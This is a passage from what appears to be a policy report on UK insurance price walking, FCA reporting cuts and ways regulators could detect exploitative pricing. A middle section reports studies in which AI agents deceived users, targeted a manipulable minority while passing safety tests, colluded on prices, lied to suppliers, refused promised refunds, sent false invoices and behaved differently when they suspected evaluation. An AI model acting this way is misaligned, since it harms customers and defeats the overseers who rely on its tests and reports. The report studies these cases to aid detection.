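Small firms spent more than twice the forecast amount on setting up, while large firms spent about a third less than forecast. Annual costs were higher than forecast for both. But these figures come from only six small firms and five large ones. Answering was voluntary, so firms that had found the rules expensive may have been keener to reply. The FCA also didn't ask firms to separate types of cost, such as new software and staff training, so they may have counted different things.

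The pricing rules accounted for about £4.6 million of large firms' average set-up cost. Direct Line's estimated repayments were more than six times that amount, so a firm could save a great deal by getting the calculation right the first time.

Reporting to the FCA made up around 12% of the annual cost of compliance for both small and large firms. Small firms spent about six times as much on the product governance rules, which include the fair value reviews. The FCA had expected small firms to spend about £10,000 a year on reporting, but they put the figure at £94,000. Large firms put theirs at £140,000, twice the forecast.

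### Cuts to reporting

The FCA began to reduce these reporting requirements in 2025, and in June it proposed to end the attestation return. According to Insurance Age's *FCA looks at removing further unnecessary data reporting*, the FCA no longer considered the return essential for monitoring compliance and said there were "more proportionate ways" to keep senior managers accountable. The proposal did not affect the ban itself.

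The FCA then removed three of the six pricing returns, effective 1 April 2026. Its *Data Decommissioning Instrument 2026* (2026) deleted an annual return on core products and two returns on closed books, one for insurers and one for intermediaries that set prices. The closed-book returns had collected some of the same information as the main returns, but only for closed books.

In June 2026 the FCA made further changes to parts of the pricing rules and to the reporting of "value measures", which indicate how much customers get for their money. The FCA's *Handbook Notice No 142* (2026) describes the aim of the wider set of changes as clearing up rules that were out of date, disproportionate, contradictory or duplicated. The FCA did not amend the section of the handbook that contains the remaining pricing returns.

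In September 2026, the FCA again consulted on value measures. Simms (2026), in *FCA opens GI consultation to reduce reporting burden*, describes the proposals as minor changes for insurers, intermediaries and managing agents (firms that run underwriting on behalf of insurers). McGee (2026), in *FCA set to simplify fair value measure data reporting*, also reports a plan to lighten reporting on value measures. The FCA did not propose dropping the pricing data.

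| Report to the FCA | Who submits it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Main pricing return (REP021) | Insurers and managing agents | Remains |
| Intermediary pricing return (REP021c) | Intermediaries that set prices | Remains |
| General pricing return (REP021e) | All firms covered by the pricing reports | Remains |
| Year-end return on core products (REP021a) | Insurers and managing agents | Ended 1 April 2026 |
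| Closed-book returns (REP021b and REP021d) | Insurers, managing agents and intermediaries that set prices | Ended 1 April 2026 |
| Attestation (REP022) | Firms covered by the pricing rules | FCA proposed ending it in June 2025 |
| Value measures | Insurers, intermediaries and managing agents | Remain, with minor changes proposed in September 2026 |

Value measures can't replace the pricing returns. The FCA's *General insurance value measures data 2024* (2025) lists indicators such as how often customers claim, how often firms accept claims, and the share of premiums that firms pay out. These can reveal poor value across a whole product. For example, the share paid out in motor insurance fell from 64% in 2022 to 56% in 2023. But none of the listed indicators compares new customers with renewing ones, and some are unreliable. In *General insurance value measures data 2025*, the FCA warned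 that firms report accepted home claims inconsistently and said it had set up an industry working group on the problem.

The case for fewer returns is that the FCA should not make firms produce data it doesn't use. The FCA's *Handbook Notice No 139* (2026) reports that all ten respondents to its consultation supported removing the three pricing returns, and that some asked why it was not removing the rest. The FCA said it would consider that in later reviews. The FCA can also rely on its Consumer Duty, which has required firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers since July 2023, and it can still order a firm to hand over pricing records if it suspects a breach.

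The savings are modest, however. The FCA had to reduce its estimate for the June 2025 proposals to about £6 million because it had included savings from returns that the proposals did not cover. Some of those savings related to possible future changes to the pricing returns, so the FCA had evidently begun to consider what cutting those returns would save.

The argument for keeping the returns is that the FCA needs a reason to suspect a firm before it investigates. Two of its three main sources of suspicion have been routine reports, and the third depends on customers noticing a problem. Before 2018 the FCA went years without demanding market-wide data on price walking, although it had the power to. An annual return gives supervisors the figures even if nobody has complained.

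In September 2026, a House of Lords committee questioned the FCA for an inquiry into consumer insurance that includes how the regulator collects and uses data on what happens to customers (Insurance Times, 2026).

Losing the attestation return would probably do little harm to detection, because it mainly records what a manager believes, and a manager can't report an unknown error. The return is useful mainly because someone has to check before signing it, and the FCA could prompt the same check by asking managers for evidence. The tenure data are harder to replace, because they can reveal price increases that neither the firm nor its customers have noticed.

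The loss of the closed-book returns is more worrying, because competition for new customers does little to hold down prices on these products. Suppose an insurer earns a margin of £40 on long-standing customers of its open products and £140 on those in a closed book. If the closed book holds 5% of its long-standing customers, the average margin is £45. A supervisor who sees only this average would have little reason to ask about the extra £5.

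## Experiments in which automated systems find exploitative strategies

Insurers chose the basic practice of price walking and used models to work out which customers to charge more. In several recent experiments, researchers gave an automated system only an objective, such as profit or user approval, and the system found an exploitative strategy that nobody had proposed. Most of these systems are large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The experiments are better evidence than the insurance case that a system can find such a strategy by itself, but nearly all of them are simulations.

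### Chatbots that learned whom to mislead

The closest parallel to pricing by likelihood to renew is in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, in which Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots to earn a thumbs up from users. Companies have good commercial reasons to do this, because the feedback is free and reflects how satisfied their customers are.

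The researchers used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, as the chatbot, and other language models to simulate its users. In each round, the chatbot held thousands of conversations, the simulated users rated them, and the researchers trained the chatbot to give more replies like those that had earned a thumbs up. Within a few rounds it was flattering and deceiving users, though nobody had told it to.

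In one setting, a user asked for help with a booking, such as a flight, and the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another setting, users described a temptation, such as taking drugs, and the chatbot learned to encourage them to give in because they gave a thumbs up to replies that did so.

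Real users would not all reward bad advice, so the researchers repeated the second setting with a mixed population. Most users now preferred sound advice, and as few as 2% were "gameable", meaning a harmful reply could win their approval. The chatbot could tell the groups apart from background details about each user, and it learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the gameable users while giving everyone else proper advice. This happened even when those details did not describe the gameable users as gullible.

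In a simplified example, 98 of 100 users give a thumbs up only to sound advice and the other two only to encouragement. A chatbot that gives everyone sound advice gets 98 thumbs up, one that gives everyone encouragement gets two, and one that adapts to each user gets all 100. An insurer earns more for the same reason when it sets separate margins for customers who shop around and customers who stay. The chatbot gains very little by targeting two people in a hundred, but training still produced this strategy.

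Standard tests mostly did not detect the change. Williams and colleagues ran the trained models through published tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Models trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original model. The test questions did not contain the cues that triggered the harmful replies. The researchers detected the behaviour because they knew which users were gameable and could compare the replies each group received, much as the FCA found price walking by comparing margins on customers of different tenures.

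Two attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. Adding safety examples, which made up as much as 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful advice but improved the models' scores on the standard tests. Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. But in the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and became more likely to talk users out of making them, which is harder to spot.

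The researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. The reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Such text may not reflect what produces a reply, so it is weak evidence of anything like intent. But the result suggests that a system's explanation of its own behavior could reassure an operator who ought to be worried.

The main weakness of the study is that the researchers created the gameable minority and decided what it would reward. The results show that training can find such people if they exist, but not how many there are. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority is plausible, and point to work by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on ratings from real people learned to mislead them about factual and coding questions. The harmful behaviour also appeared in another family of models, Gemma-2, at sizes up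 to 27 billion parameters. But the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, whereas a lifetime value model optimizes over years of renewals, and training over longer conversations was unstable.

### Pricing agents that kept prices high

Firms can also overcharge all their customers by not competing with each other. Agreeing to do this breaks competition law in most countries. Economists have asked whether pricing programs could reach the same result without an agreement.

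Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that, in a simulation, pricing programs could learn to hold prices above the competitive level and to punish a rival that cut its price. The programs used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which a program keeps a running score for each action in each situation. Critics doubted that the same would happen in practice, because the programs needed long and costly training and competitors could easily exploit them.

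Language models need no such training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, which they last revised in August 2026, put two pricing agents built on GPT-4 into the market that Calvano's team had used. With prices in the simplest units, a firm's sales in each period are:

sales = 100 × A ÷ (A + B + 1)

Here A is e^(4 × (2 − own price)) and B is the same expression with the rival's price. Each unit costs 1 to supply. The table gives the formula's results for three pairs of prices.

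| | Prices | Units sold | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms compete | 1.47 and 1.47 | 47 and 47 | 22.3 and 22.3 |
| Both charge what a monopolist would | 1.92 and 1.92 | 36 and 36 | 33.7 and 33.7 |
| One firm undercuts the other | 1.66 and 1.92 | 62 and 22 | 41.2 and 20.0 |

A firm that undercuts its rival gains about 7 in the first period. If the rival then competes permanently, the firm earns about 11 less in every later period than it would have at the monopoly price. High prices can therefore last without any agreement, as long as each firm expects the other to retaliate.

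The researchers did not give the agents the formula or tell them that their rivals were programs. In each of 300 periods, an agent received both firms' recent prices, its own sales and profits, and its notes from the previous period. The agents could communicate with each other only through prices. Each agent's top priority was to "set prices which maximize the user's profit in the long run".

Fish and colleagues tested two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. The first added that the agent should not take actions that "undermine profitability". The second mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were much higher with the first, which brought total profits close to those of a monopolist. A manager could easily have written either version without thinking about competition law.

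The researchers could tell the prices were too high because they had designed the market and could calculate the competitive price. To find out why the agents kept prices up, they searched 88,419 sentences from the agents' written plans. Only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. They then rewound the runs to an early period, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let the simulation continue. The agents set substantially higher prices.

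This shows that such a sentence can raise prices, which a simple correlation could not show. It doesn't show that concern about price wars explains most of the effect, since fewer than three sentences in a thousand mentioned one. Some agents priced above the monopoly level, where charging more reduces both firms' profits. That looks more like excessive caution about cutting prices than a calculated cartel.

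Fish and colleagues found similar behaviour in versions of the experiment with noisy demand, with firms that used different pricing programs, and with the newer model GPT-5.2. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) also found collusion in markets where firms choose how much of several products to sell, with the agents dividing the products between themselves.

The main experiment has only two firms, though, and each sees the other's price in every period. A typical customer in Coen and colleagues' study of motor insurance received quotes from 26 firms. With that many competitors, an agent that kept its price high would probably lose its customers to one that didn't.

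### Agents that run a business

*Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, gives an agent control of a whole business instead of just its prices. The agent spends a simulated year running a vending machine in San Francisco. It starts with $500, finds suppliers by email, negotiates with them, sets prices and handles refund requests. It is told that only its bank balance at the end of the year counts. In a version called Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email each other.

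Andon Labs designed the test to measure whether models can manage a long task without losing track of it. Models have also misbehaved in it. In February 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund for an expired Snickers bar and then did not pay it, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. It reasoned that "every dollar matters". Radio Royal reported that it also agreed with a rival to fix the price of bottled water, which rose to $3.

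A test in July 2026 brought together Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3. The Ukrainian journalist Sizov (2026) describes one episode in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*. The agents were paying $1.50 a bottle for drinks, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Suppose two vending machines sell 100 bottles a day in total, and customers always choose the cheaper machine but split evenly when prices are equal. Each machine makes a daily profit of $32.50 if both keep to the agreement, while one that undercuts the other by a cent makes $64.

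Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all the runs, compared with two for the GPT model and one for Kimi, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It paid customers just $8.54 in six Arena runs. It once identified price fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but later made similar proposals.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports tests from September in which none of the three newer models colluded. The table combines these results with those for two earlier models. The balances are averages from six runs in which each model operated alone.

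| Model | Final balance | Price fixing | Lies to suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Not reported | No |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | No | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined it in all six Arena games | Yes |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | No | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected it about 30 times | Yes |

Andon Labs found the lies by reading the agents' emails, notes and written reasoning. Models often misremember prices, so it counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if the reasoning showed the model had made up the number on purpose. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for each soda but told another supplier it paid $1.00, and that supplier matched the false price. Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 also refused refunds to customers.

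The highest earner in the table never lied, so an agent did not need to deceive suppliers to do well. In the example of shoppers and stayers, by contrast, the most profitable prices were the exploitative ones. Agents' behaviour in the vending tests depended on the model as well as the objective. Opus 5 and its successor, Opus 5.5, were both trying to maximise their bank balance, but Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in every Arena game and Opus 5.5 never took part in one. They faced different rivals, but that doesn't explain why Opus 5.5 rejected the idea of a cartel so many times.

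The vending agents also probably didn't discover their strategies. Price fixing and false quotes are old business tactics, and both are described in the text used to train language models. The chatbots in the 2024 experiment learned by trial and error which users would reward bad advice. The vending agents were more like the insurers than the insurers' models, because they applied strategies they could already describe. Opus 5 could even name the relevant law.

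### Comparison with price walking

The table sets the three groups of experiments beside price walking.

| | Price walking | Chatbots trained on approval | Pricing agents | Vending agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did anyone specify the strategy? | Firms chose the basic practice, and models set individual margins | No, but researchers created users who rewarded it | No, though the wording of the instructions affected prices | No, but the instructions counted only money |
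| Could the operator see it? | Yes, by comparing margins across tenures | Only by checking replies to the users it targeted | Yes, if the operator knew the competitive price | Yes, in emails and written reasoning |
| Did it single out people less able to respond? | Yes, those unlikely to leave | Yes, those open to manipulation | No, every customer paid more | Not clearly, since agents refused refunds widely |
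| Did it appear in outcome data? | Yes, in margins by tenure | Not in average scores, but clearly when split by type of user | Yes, in prices and profits | Partly, in prices and refunds but not in lies |

Price walking was hard for customers to notice because it harmed only some of them, and the same was true of the chatbots. Most users got good advice, just as most people who shopped around got cheap insurance, so neither group had much reason to complain. The pricing agents, by contrast, harmed everyone equally. Customers could not have escaped by haggling or switching, but a competition authority could in principle have seen the harm in average prices, without dividing customers into groups.

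An operator could not always have recognized an exploitative strategy from its results. A firm that used one of Fish's pricing agents would have seen rising profits and no instruction to collude, and could have concluded that the software was working well. An insurer with a profitable retention model could have made the same mistake.

The vending agents left much more evidence of how they reached their decisions than insurers' pricing models, which produced only prices. Anyone who compares the agents' emails with the invoices can find fake quotes, which do not show up in a bank balance. But each agent generates between 3,000 and 6,000 messages in a full simulated year, so a human manager would have to know which ones to check.

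### Simulated customers and ruthless instructions

A simulated customer can't write to a newspaper, complain to an ombudsman or sue. In the vending tests, the agents could email their management, but management never intervened. Sizov reports that it only replied that it had received the report and might or might not act. Refusing a refund therefore carried almost no penalty, whereas a real business would risk its reputation and perhaps a fine. The unethical optimization principle describes this situation, in which an objective leaves out the penalties for bad behaviour.

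The agents may also have recognised that the business was not real. Andon Labs' post *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* notes that a model can excuse misconduct if it doesn't think its actions affect real people. A simulation can also make a model behave better. Opus 4.8 declined to collude, apparently because it expected the simulation to punish collusion. A model that behaves well for that reason might behave worse in a real market if it thought nobody was checking.

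The instructions are another problem, because a model could reasonably read them as permission to play a ruthless game. According to Radio Royal's account of the February test, Opus 4.6 was told to do "whatever it takes". The simulation also includes suppliers who try to cheat the agent, so bluffing them is not quite the same as deceiving an honest business. Refusing to pay a refund that the agent has already promised is harder to excuse.

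Harsh instructions can't explain all the results. Fish and colleagues asked only for long-run profit, and the chatbots received no instruction about approval. The insurers' models also had no term for fairness in their objectives. Experiments that count only money are a fair test of what happens when a firm does the same, but they are weaker evidence about a firm that gives its agents rules and checks whether they follow them.

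The only long-running real shop in this group of studies was too generous to its customers. Anthropic put a Claude agent in charge of the small shop, and it gave discounts indiscriminately and handed out too many free items. After the company added a second agent as chief executive, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. Even so, the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. These were different models from the ones that later formed cartels, and their customers were real people who could bargain with them.

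### Evidence from real markets

In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven AI agents each received $300 in real money, a computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible. Over 72 hours, Qwen 3.8 invoiced strangers $12,431 for work it had not done, a method it turned to after email providers blocked its messages. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 email addresses of job seekers and sent them spam. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices, and the seven agents earned nothing.

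Nobody had suggested false invoices, so the agent found this harmful strategy itself. But the strategy was crude, because the agent did not work out who was most likely to pay, and the recipients could see the bill.

In late 2026, Andon Labs ran a more restrained test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which three models each started five real businesses. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that each business had $1,000, and that the rules banned cold outreach and required easy refunds. All 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with an average loss of $89 per business and no sales. Together the businesses made 12 sales, far too few for any system to learn which customers it could overcharge, whereas an insurer that price walked had millions of customers and years of records.

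Evidence from established firms is harder to interpret. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Adams, Fang, Liu and Wang, which found that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. The software might have weakened competition, but it might also have predicted demand better, and firms whose markups were already growing may have been more inclined to adopt it.

Eversight, a pricing tool from the grocery delivery company Instacart, let retailers test how shoppers reacted to different prices. According to the law firm Mintz (2026), some shoppers saw prices up to about 23% higher than others did for the same basket at the same time. People set up these tests, which resemble the live price tests that insurers used to fit their retention models. Any price test charges different people different amounts, so the 23% gap alone is not evidence that the software had learned who would pay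 more.

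## How regulators could find such strategies earlier

In most of the AI experiments, researchers could recognise exploitation because they had designed the customers or the market. A regulator lacks that advantage and has to rely on evidence from firms' records, systems, customers and staff.

### Splitting outcome data by customer group

The FCA measured price walking by comparing insurers' margins on customers with different tenures. The comparison required each customer's premium, expected claims cost and characteristics, all of which insurers already held. Someone also had to think of splitting the data by tenure, which was easy because newspapers had complained about renewal prices for years. A strategy that a machine finds may target a group that nobody has thought of.

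A regulator can search for such groups statistically. A regression tree, a standard method, finds the yes-or-no question that best separates high-margin customers from low-margin ones, splits them by their answers, and repeats this within each group. On the FCA's home insurance data, it would probably have identified tenure within a few splits, because margins rose steeply with it.

Searching many groups of customers can produce false alarms. A regulator with 20 yes-or-no facts about each customer can form 760 groups by combining the answers to any two. If it flags every group whose average margin differs from everyone else's by more than chance would produce 5% of the time, it will flag about 38 groups even at a firm that treats all its customers alike.

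The regulator could demand much stronger evidence by dividing the 5% significance threshold by 760, the number of groups tested. The smallest gap it would flag in a group of 500 customers, with a standard deviation in margins of 20 points, would then rise from about 1.8 points to 3.6. Or it could search half of the data, pick the ten most suspicious groups, and test only those ten on the other half. If the firm had done nothing wrong, this would produce an average of one false alarm every two searches.

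Neither correction removes real differences that have legitimate causes. For example, a search would flag low-risk customers every time because of the fixed expenses in their premiums. Someone still has to investigate why each flagged group pays more.

The search also can't find a group if the data leave out the trait that defines it. For example, a chatbot might give worse deals to people who write hesitantly, while the firm reports only age, postcode and tenure. If 2% of customers lose £50 each, the average loss across all customers is £1, so the harm is hard to see in the averages.

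*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) recommends that the FCA build AI tools to spot emerging harms and patterns across firms "that no individual firm can see". Searching would then take much less work. But the tools would need detailed customer data, and the FCA has recently been cutting its routine pricing returns.

### Changing one fact about a customer

Instead of comparing different customers, an investigator can put the same customer through the firm's system twice and change one thing. Let f be the price the system gives, x everything about the customer that stays the same, and a and b two values of the attribute under test. The difference is:

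D = f(x, a) − f(x, b)

The UK ban applies this test by forbidding insurers to charge a renewing customer more than they would charge the same person as a new customer. If the FCA had asked insurers in 2013 to price a sample of renewing customers as if they were new, it could have measured price walking directly for each one. The changing mix of customers, which complicated the later analysis, could not have affected the result.

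The hard part is deciding what belongs in x. Suppose a pricing system does not use tenure but adds £40 for anyone who has not contacted the firm in three years, including Joan. If the investigator changes only Joan's tenure, from five years to none, the price stays the same and D is zero. If the investigator rebuilds her record as a new customer's, the record no longer shows three years without contact, and the £40 is removed. The equivalent new business price requires the second approach, which keeps what the firm knows about Joan's risk and drops the rest of her history with the firm.

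Investigators can also apply the test to a chatbot, with some extra work. Suppose an insurer lets a chatbot offer up to £60 off to customers who ask to cancel. One customer's renewal price is £300, the same as a new customer would pay. An investigator sends the same cancellation request 400 times from copies of her account. In half of the messages, the customer adds that she finds comparison websites confusing.

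A chatbot may give a different answer each time, so the investigator compares averages:

D = average price with the extra sentence − average price without it

D = £275 − £260 = £15

If individual offers have a standard deviation of £20, the 95% range for D is about £11 to £19, so the chatbot almost certainly charges the confused customer more. With only ten messages of each kind, the range would be roughly −£3 to £33, and the investigator couldn't rule out chance. A single suspicious conversation is very weak evidence. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* notes that varying answers also make it difficult to reconstruct what happened and why.

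The insurer in this example has not broken the price walking ban, because both customers pay less than £300. The test has found a strategy that resembles price walking, and the FCA would need a different rule to act on it.

An investigator with no particular suspicion could change each attribute in turn and rank the attributes by their effect on price. For a pricing model with 400 attributes and a sample of 1,000 customers, that means 400,000 altered quotes, which a computer can produce quickly. Testing a chatbot the same way would take 80 million conversations if each altered query needed 200, so the investigator would have to choose which changes to test.

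Agents can also behave differently when they suspect a test, as some of the vending machine experiments suggested. Replaying real past conversations with one sentence changed should make a test harder to recognise. And a firm can pass while harming customers in ways the test doesn't cover, such as brand cycling.

### Reading objectives and price experiments

Both of those methods need a working system that customers, or at least testers, can use. A regulator could start earlier by examining what the firm has set the system to maximise, which limits the firm has imposed and what it has tried out on customers.

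A regulator would learn more from a system's inputs and what it is free to decide than from its objective, since treating every profit target as a warning would mean investigating nearly every firm. An optimiser can exploit a customer's reluctance to leave only if it can set terms for individual customers and has information that predicts that reluctance. Most home and motor insurers met both conditions by 2018, and an inspector could have established that from a list of model factors.

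*Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), a report by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), similarly warns that the risk of manipulation may be greater where agents optimise for engagement, conversion (turning enquiries into sales) or other commercial objectives. But the wording of an instruction can have effects an inspector wouldn't guess. In Fish's pricing experiments, a phrase about not undermining profitability led to much higher prices, though few compliance officers would have objected to the phrase.

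Records of experiments, such as insurers' live price tests, are more revealing. Online firms run A/B tests, in which they show customers different versions of a page or offer and compare the results. Because the firm assigns the versions itself, often at random, its files may contain good evidence of cause and effect. If a firm added a step to its cancellation process, found that 4% more customers stayed, and kept the step, the file would show both the effect and that someone at the firm knew about it. Such records could have shown what insurers knew, which the FCA's pricing data could not.

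The CMA already uses A/B tests as evidence on how firms compete on things other than price. A UK note in the OECD's *Competition and Consumer Policy in Digital Markets* (2026) lists them, "where available", alongside complaints, switching rates, and analysis of how customers sign up and cancel.

The FCA's AI Live Testing service gives it an early look at some AI systems by letting firms try them in real markets with the regulator's support. The FCA wants to learn how the systems perform "in practice and not just in theory" and to identify risks early. A separate scheme, the Supercharged Sandbox, is for firms that are still experimenting. The FCA planned two groups of roughly five to ten firms each for live testing, the first starting in October 2025, and promised an evaluation report after about a year. The FCA says testing for a later round of applicants began in April 2026.

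Live testing is a poor way to catch exploitation, though it may teach the regulator what to look for. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA publishes feedback statement on AI live testing service* describes it as voluntary, with competitive selection. A firm that doesn't want to discuss its retention system has no reason to apply. The uses of AI that the FCA mentioned included help with debt, financial advice and complaints handling. Some respondents also worried about how much they could learn about models supplied by other companies, and a firm that can't inspect its supplier's model can't show the regulator what the supplier trained it to do.

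### Test customers from outside

Newspapers and consumer groups can run the counterfactual test from the customer's side, without any legal powers. They invent two customers who differ in one respect, request quotes for both and compare the prices. The 2018 newspaper investigation did this with customers named Mohammed Smith and John Smith.

Testing prices with invented customers works well for new-customer quotes but badly for renewals, because a tester can't insure an imaginary house for five years to see what happens to the premium. This method could therefore have detected almost no price walking, but real customers could have helped. If several hundred volunteers had sent a consumer group their renewal letters and asked the same insurer for a new-customer quote that day, the group could have measured the difference between the two prices well before 2018. It would have needed to include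 people who don't normally look at their renewal letters, and they rarely volunteer for such studies.

Chatbots are easier to test because anyone can start a conversation. But testers usually use new accounts, so a system that treats customers according to their history will treat testers as newcomers. New accounts are least representative of long-standing customers, who are most at risk from a strategy like price walking.

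Firms can also dispute figures that a regulator collects from outside the firms. In November 2026 the CMA published early findings from its study of private dentistry. Cardell (2026) wrote in *Update on the CMA's private dentistry market study* that patients could not make well-informed choices. A week later, Borland (2026) reported in *CMA criticised for using AI to obtain figures around private fees* that the CMA was facing criticism for relying on figures obtained by AI when it accused dentists of price variation and a lack of transparency. Automated collection lets a regulator check far more prices than human shoppers could, but if the industry contests the results, the regulator will probably need the firms' own records to settle the dispute.

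### Complaints and whistleblowers

Complaints cost a regulator little to collect, and they sometimes reveal a problem before it appears in any data, as in the case of Mr A's £1,400 premium. But the number of complaints can mislead a regulator about where the harm is greatest. Suppose an insurer overcharges 100,000 shoppers by £10 each and 100,000 stayers by £80 each. If 2% of the shoppers notice and complain, but only 0.1% of the stayers do, the regulator receives 2,000 complaints about the small overcharge and 100 about the large one.

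A partial remedy is to contact customers who haven't complained. The regulator could have a firm pick a few hundred at random, show them what a new customer would pay, and ask whether they already knew. For insurance in 2013, this would have revealed both the gap between what existing and new customers paid and customers' lack of awareness of it.

Whistleblowers can tell regulators things that customers can't know. An analyst who built a retention model, for example, could have quickly explained how the firm used it. But price walking was legal and nearly every competitor did it, so there was little to report. Whistleblowers are most useful when a firm hides something that its staff know is wrong. If an optimiser has found a harmful strategy and nobody at the firm has noticed, the most an employee can report is that the firm never checked.

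### Duties that name no practice

The FCA's Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, requires financial firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm, give customers the information they need and help them pursue their financial objectives. A firm can breach the Duty through a practice that no rule mentions. Firms must also monitor the results customers get, including whether some groups do worse than others, and fix any problems.

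The insurer with the retention chatbot, for instance, would have to explain why it charged confused customers more. The Duty also shifts the search for harmful strategies to the firm, which has the data and can run its own system as often as it likes.

Price walking is now publicly known, so an insurer should have only a weak defence if it argues that a harm surprised it and therefore falls outside a duty about foreseeable harm. An insurer that lets a system choose individual retention offers may not be able to predict which customers will lose out, but it can certainly predict that the system will offer less to people who seem unlikely to leave.

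Insurers were under a general duty to treat customers fairly throughout the years they price walked. It didn't stop them, and the FCA eventually had to name the practice and ban it. The Consumer Duty is more demanding, especially about monitoring, but harm could still go unnoticed because a firm that looks at the wrong groups can conclude in good faith that its customers are doing fine.

Outside financial services, general consumer law serves a similar purpose. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent as they are for an employee, even if another company built it. It says they should test the agent before use, have a person regularly check its exchanges with customers, and fix problems quickly. A business that breaks consumer law could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate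 customers. One of the guidance's examples is an agent that handles refunds, a task in which several of the vending agents misbehaved.

Specific rules are easier to enforce. In April 2025, the CMA gained the power to fine firms directly for breaches of consumer law. A year later it announced that two driving schools owned by the AA would refund more than £760,000 to learner drivers and that the AA would pay a £4.2 million fine. The schools had left unavoidable fees out of their advertised prices, which the law now specifically bans. The CMA only had to compare the advertised price with the full price, whereas a case about unfair personalised offers would require arguing over what counts as unfair.

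### Official positions in late 2026

The FCA says it does "not plan to introduce extra regulations for AI" and expects existing frameworks to deal with many of the risks. Its chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, said the FCA would apply the Consumer Duty and the senior managers regime to AI agents, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025).

The Mills Review of July 2026 broadly agrees. It drew on 140 written submissions and found the overall framework sound. No firm asked to change the rules that hold senior managers accountable, although many were working out how to comply as they automated more decisions. The review warns that AI could "enable opaque or individualised pricing" and exploit vulnerabilities, but it expects the larger change in risk to come from many firms relying on the same models and suppliers. Price walking is a useful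 comparison because it spread across a whole market without shared software.

In October 2026 the FCA followed this with examples of good and poor practice, in the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026). On 30 October it joined the CMA, the communications regulator Ofcom and the data protection regulator in a statement on how existing law applies to personal AI agents, the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026). (The DRCF is the forum through which the four regulators work together.)

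The FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) on 24 November. Albu (2026) explains in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that firms remain responsible for an AI system whether they build it or buy it. They should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy it has, what risks it creates, and what controls it needs in real time and under stress. The FCA will keep assessing these services as they change, which matters for systems that learn after launch. It also plans an "Agentic Policy Sprint" with firms, technology companies and policymakers. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) adds that the existing requirements to monitor customers' outcomes and take remedial action also apply to agents.

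Much of the statement concerns agents that work for customers, which could weaken price walking more than any rule. If every stayer had an agent that compared prices each year, an insurer would face only shoppers, and its best margin in the earlier example would fall from £240 to £75. Mills suggests that agents moving customers' money continuously could in theory change pricing in savings and insurance. But the FCA also wants firms to work out how to tell when they are dealing with an agent, because they need to check what the customer has authorised. The same information would let a pricing model identify customers without one, who would become the new stayers. Regulators could start now to collect prices split by whether the customer used an agent, before a price gap between the two groups appears.

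The CMA maintains that the law already applies. On 24 November, the day Meta launched its personal agent Muse in the UK, the CMA (2026) repeated that consumer protection rules cover such products. In its March report, the CMA warns of "agentic collusion", in which firms' pricing agents react to each other and competition weakens without any explicit communication. Businesses remain responsible for prices that AI helps to set. According to Osborne Clarke's *CMA trains crosshairs on pricing algorithms and AI agents in the UK* (2026), the CMA has identified four categories of collusion risk from algorithms and AI. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports that the CMA has also invested in its own AI tools to detect breaches of competition law.

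New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, which took effect in November 2025, requires many businesses to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. It doesn't limit the price, and it exempts insurers. The notice also doesn't tell customers whether they are paying more or less than other people, so it gives them less information than the UK's 2017 renewal notices, which included last year's premium. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered eight suppliers, including Mastercard and McKinsey, to provide information about pricing services that use personal data. By investigating the firms that build or advise on pricing systems, a regulator could find the same method at many sellers at once.

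### The case for holding back

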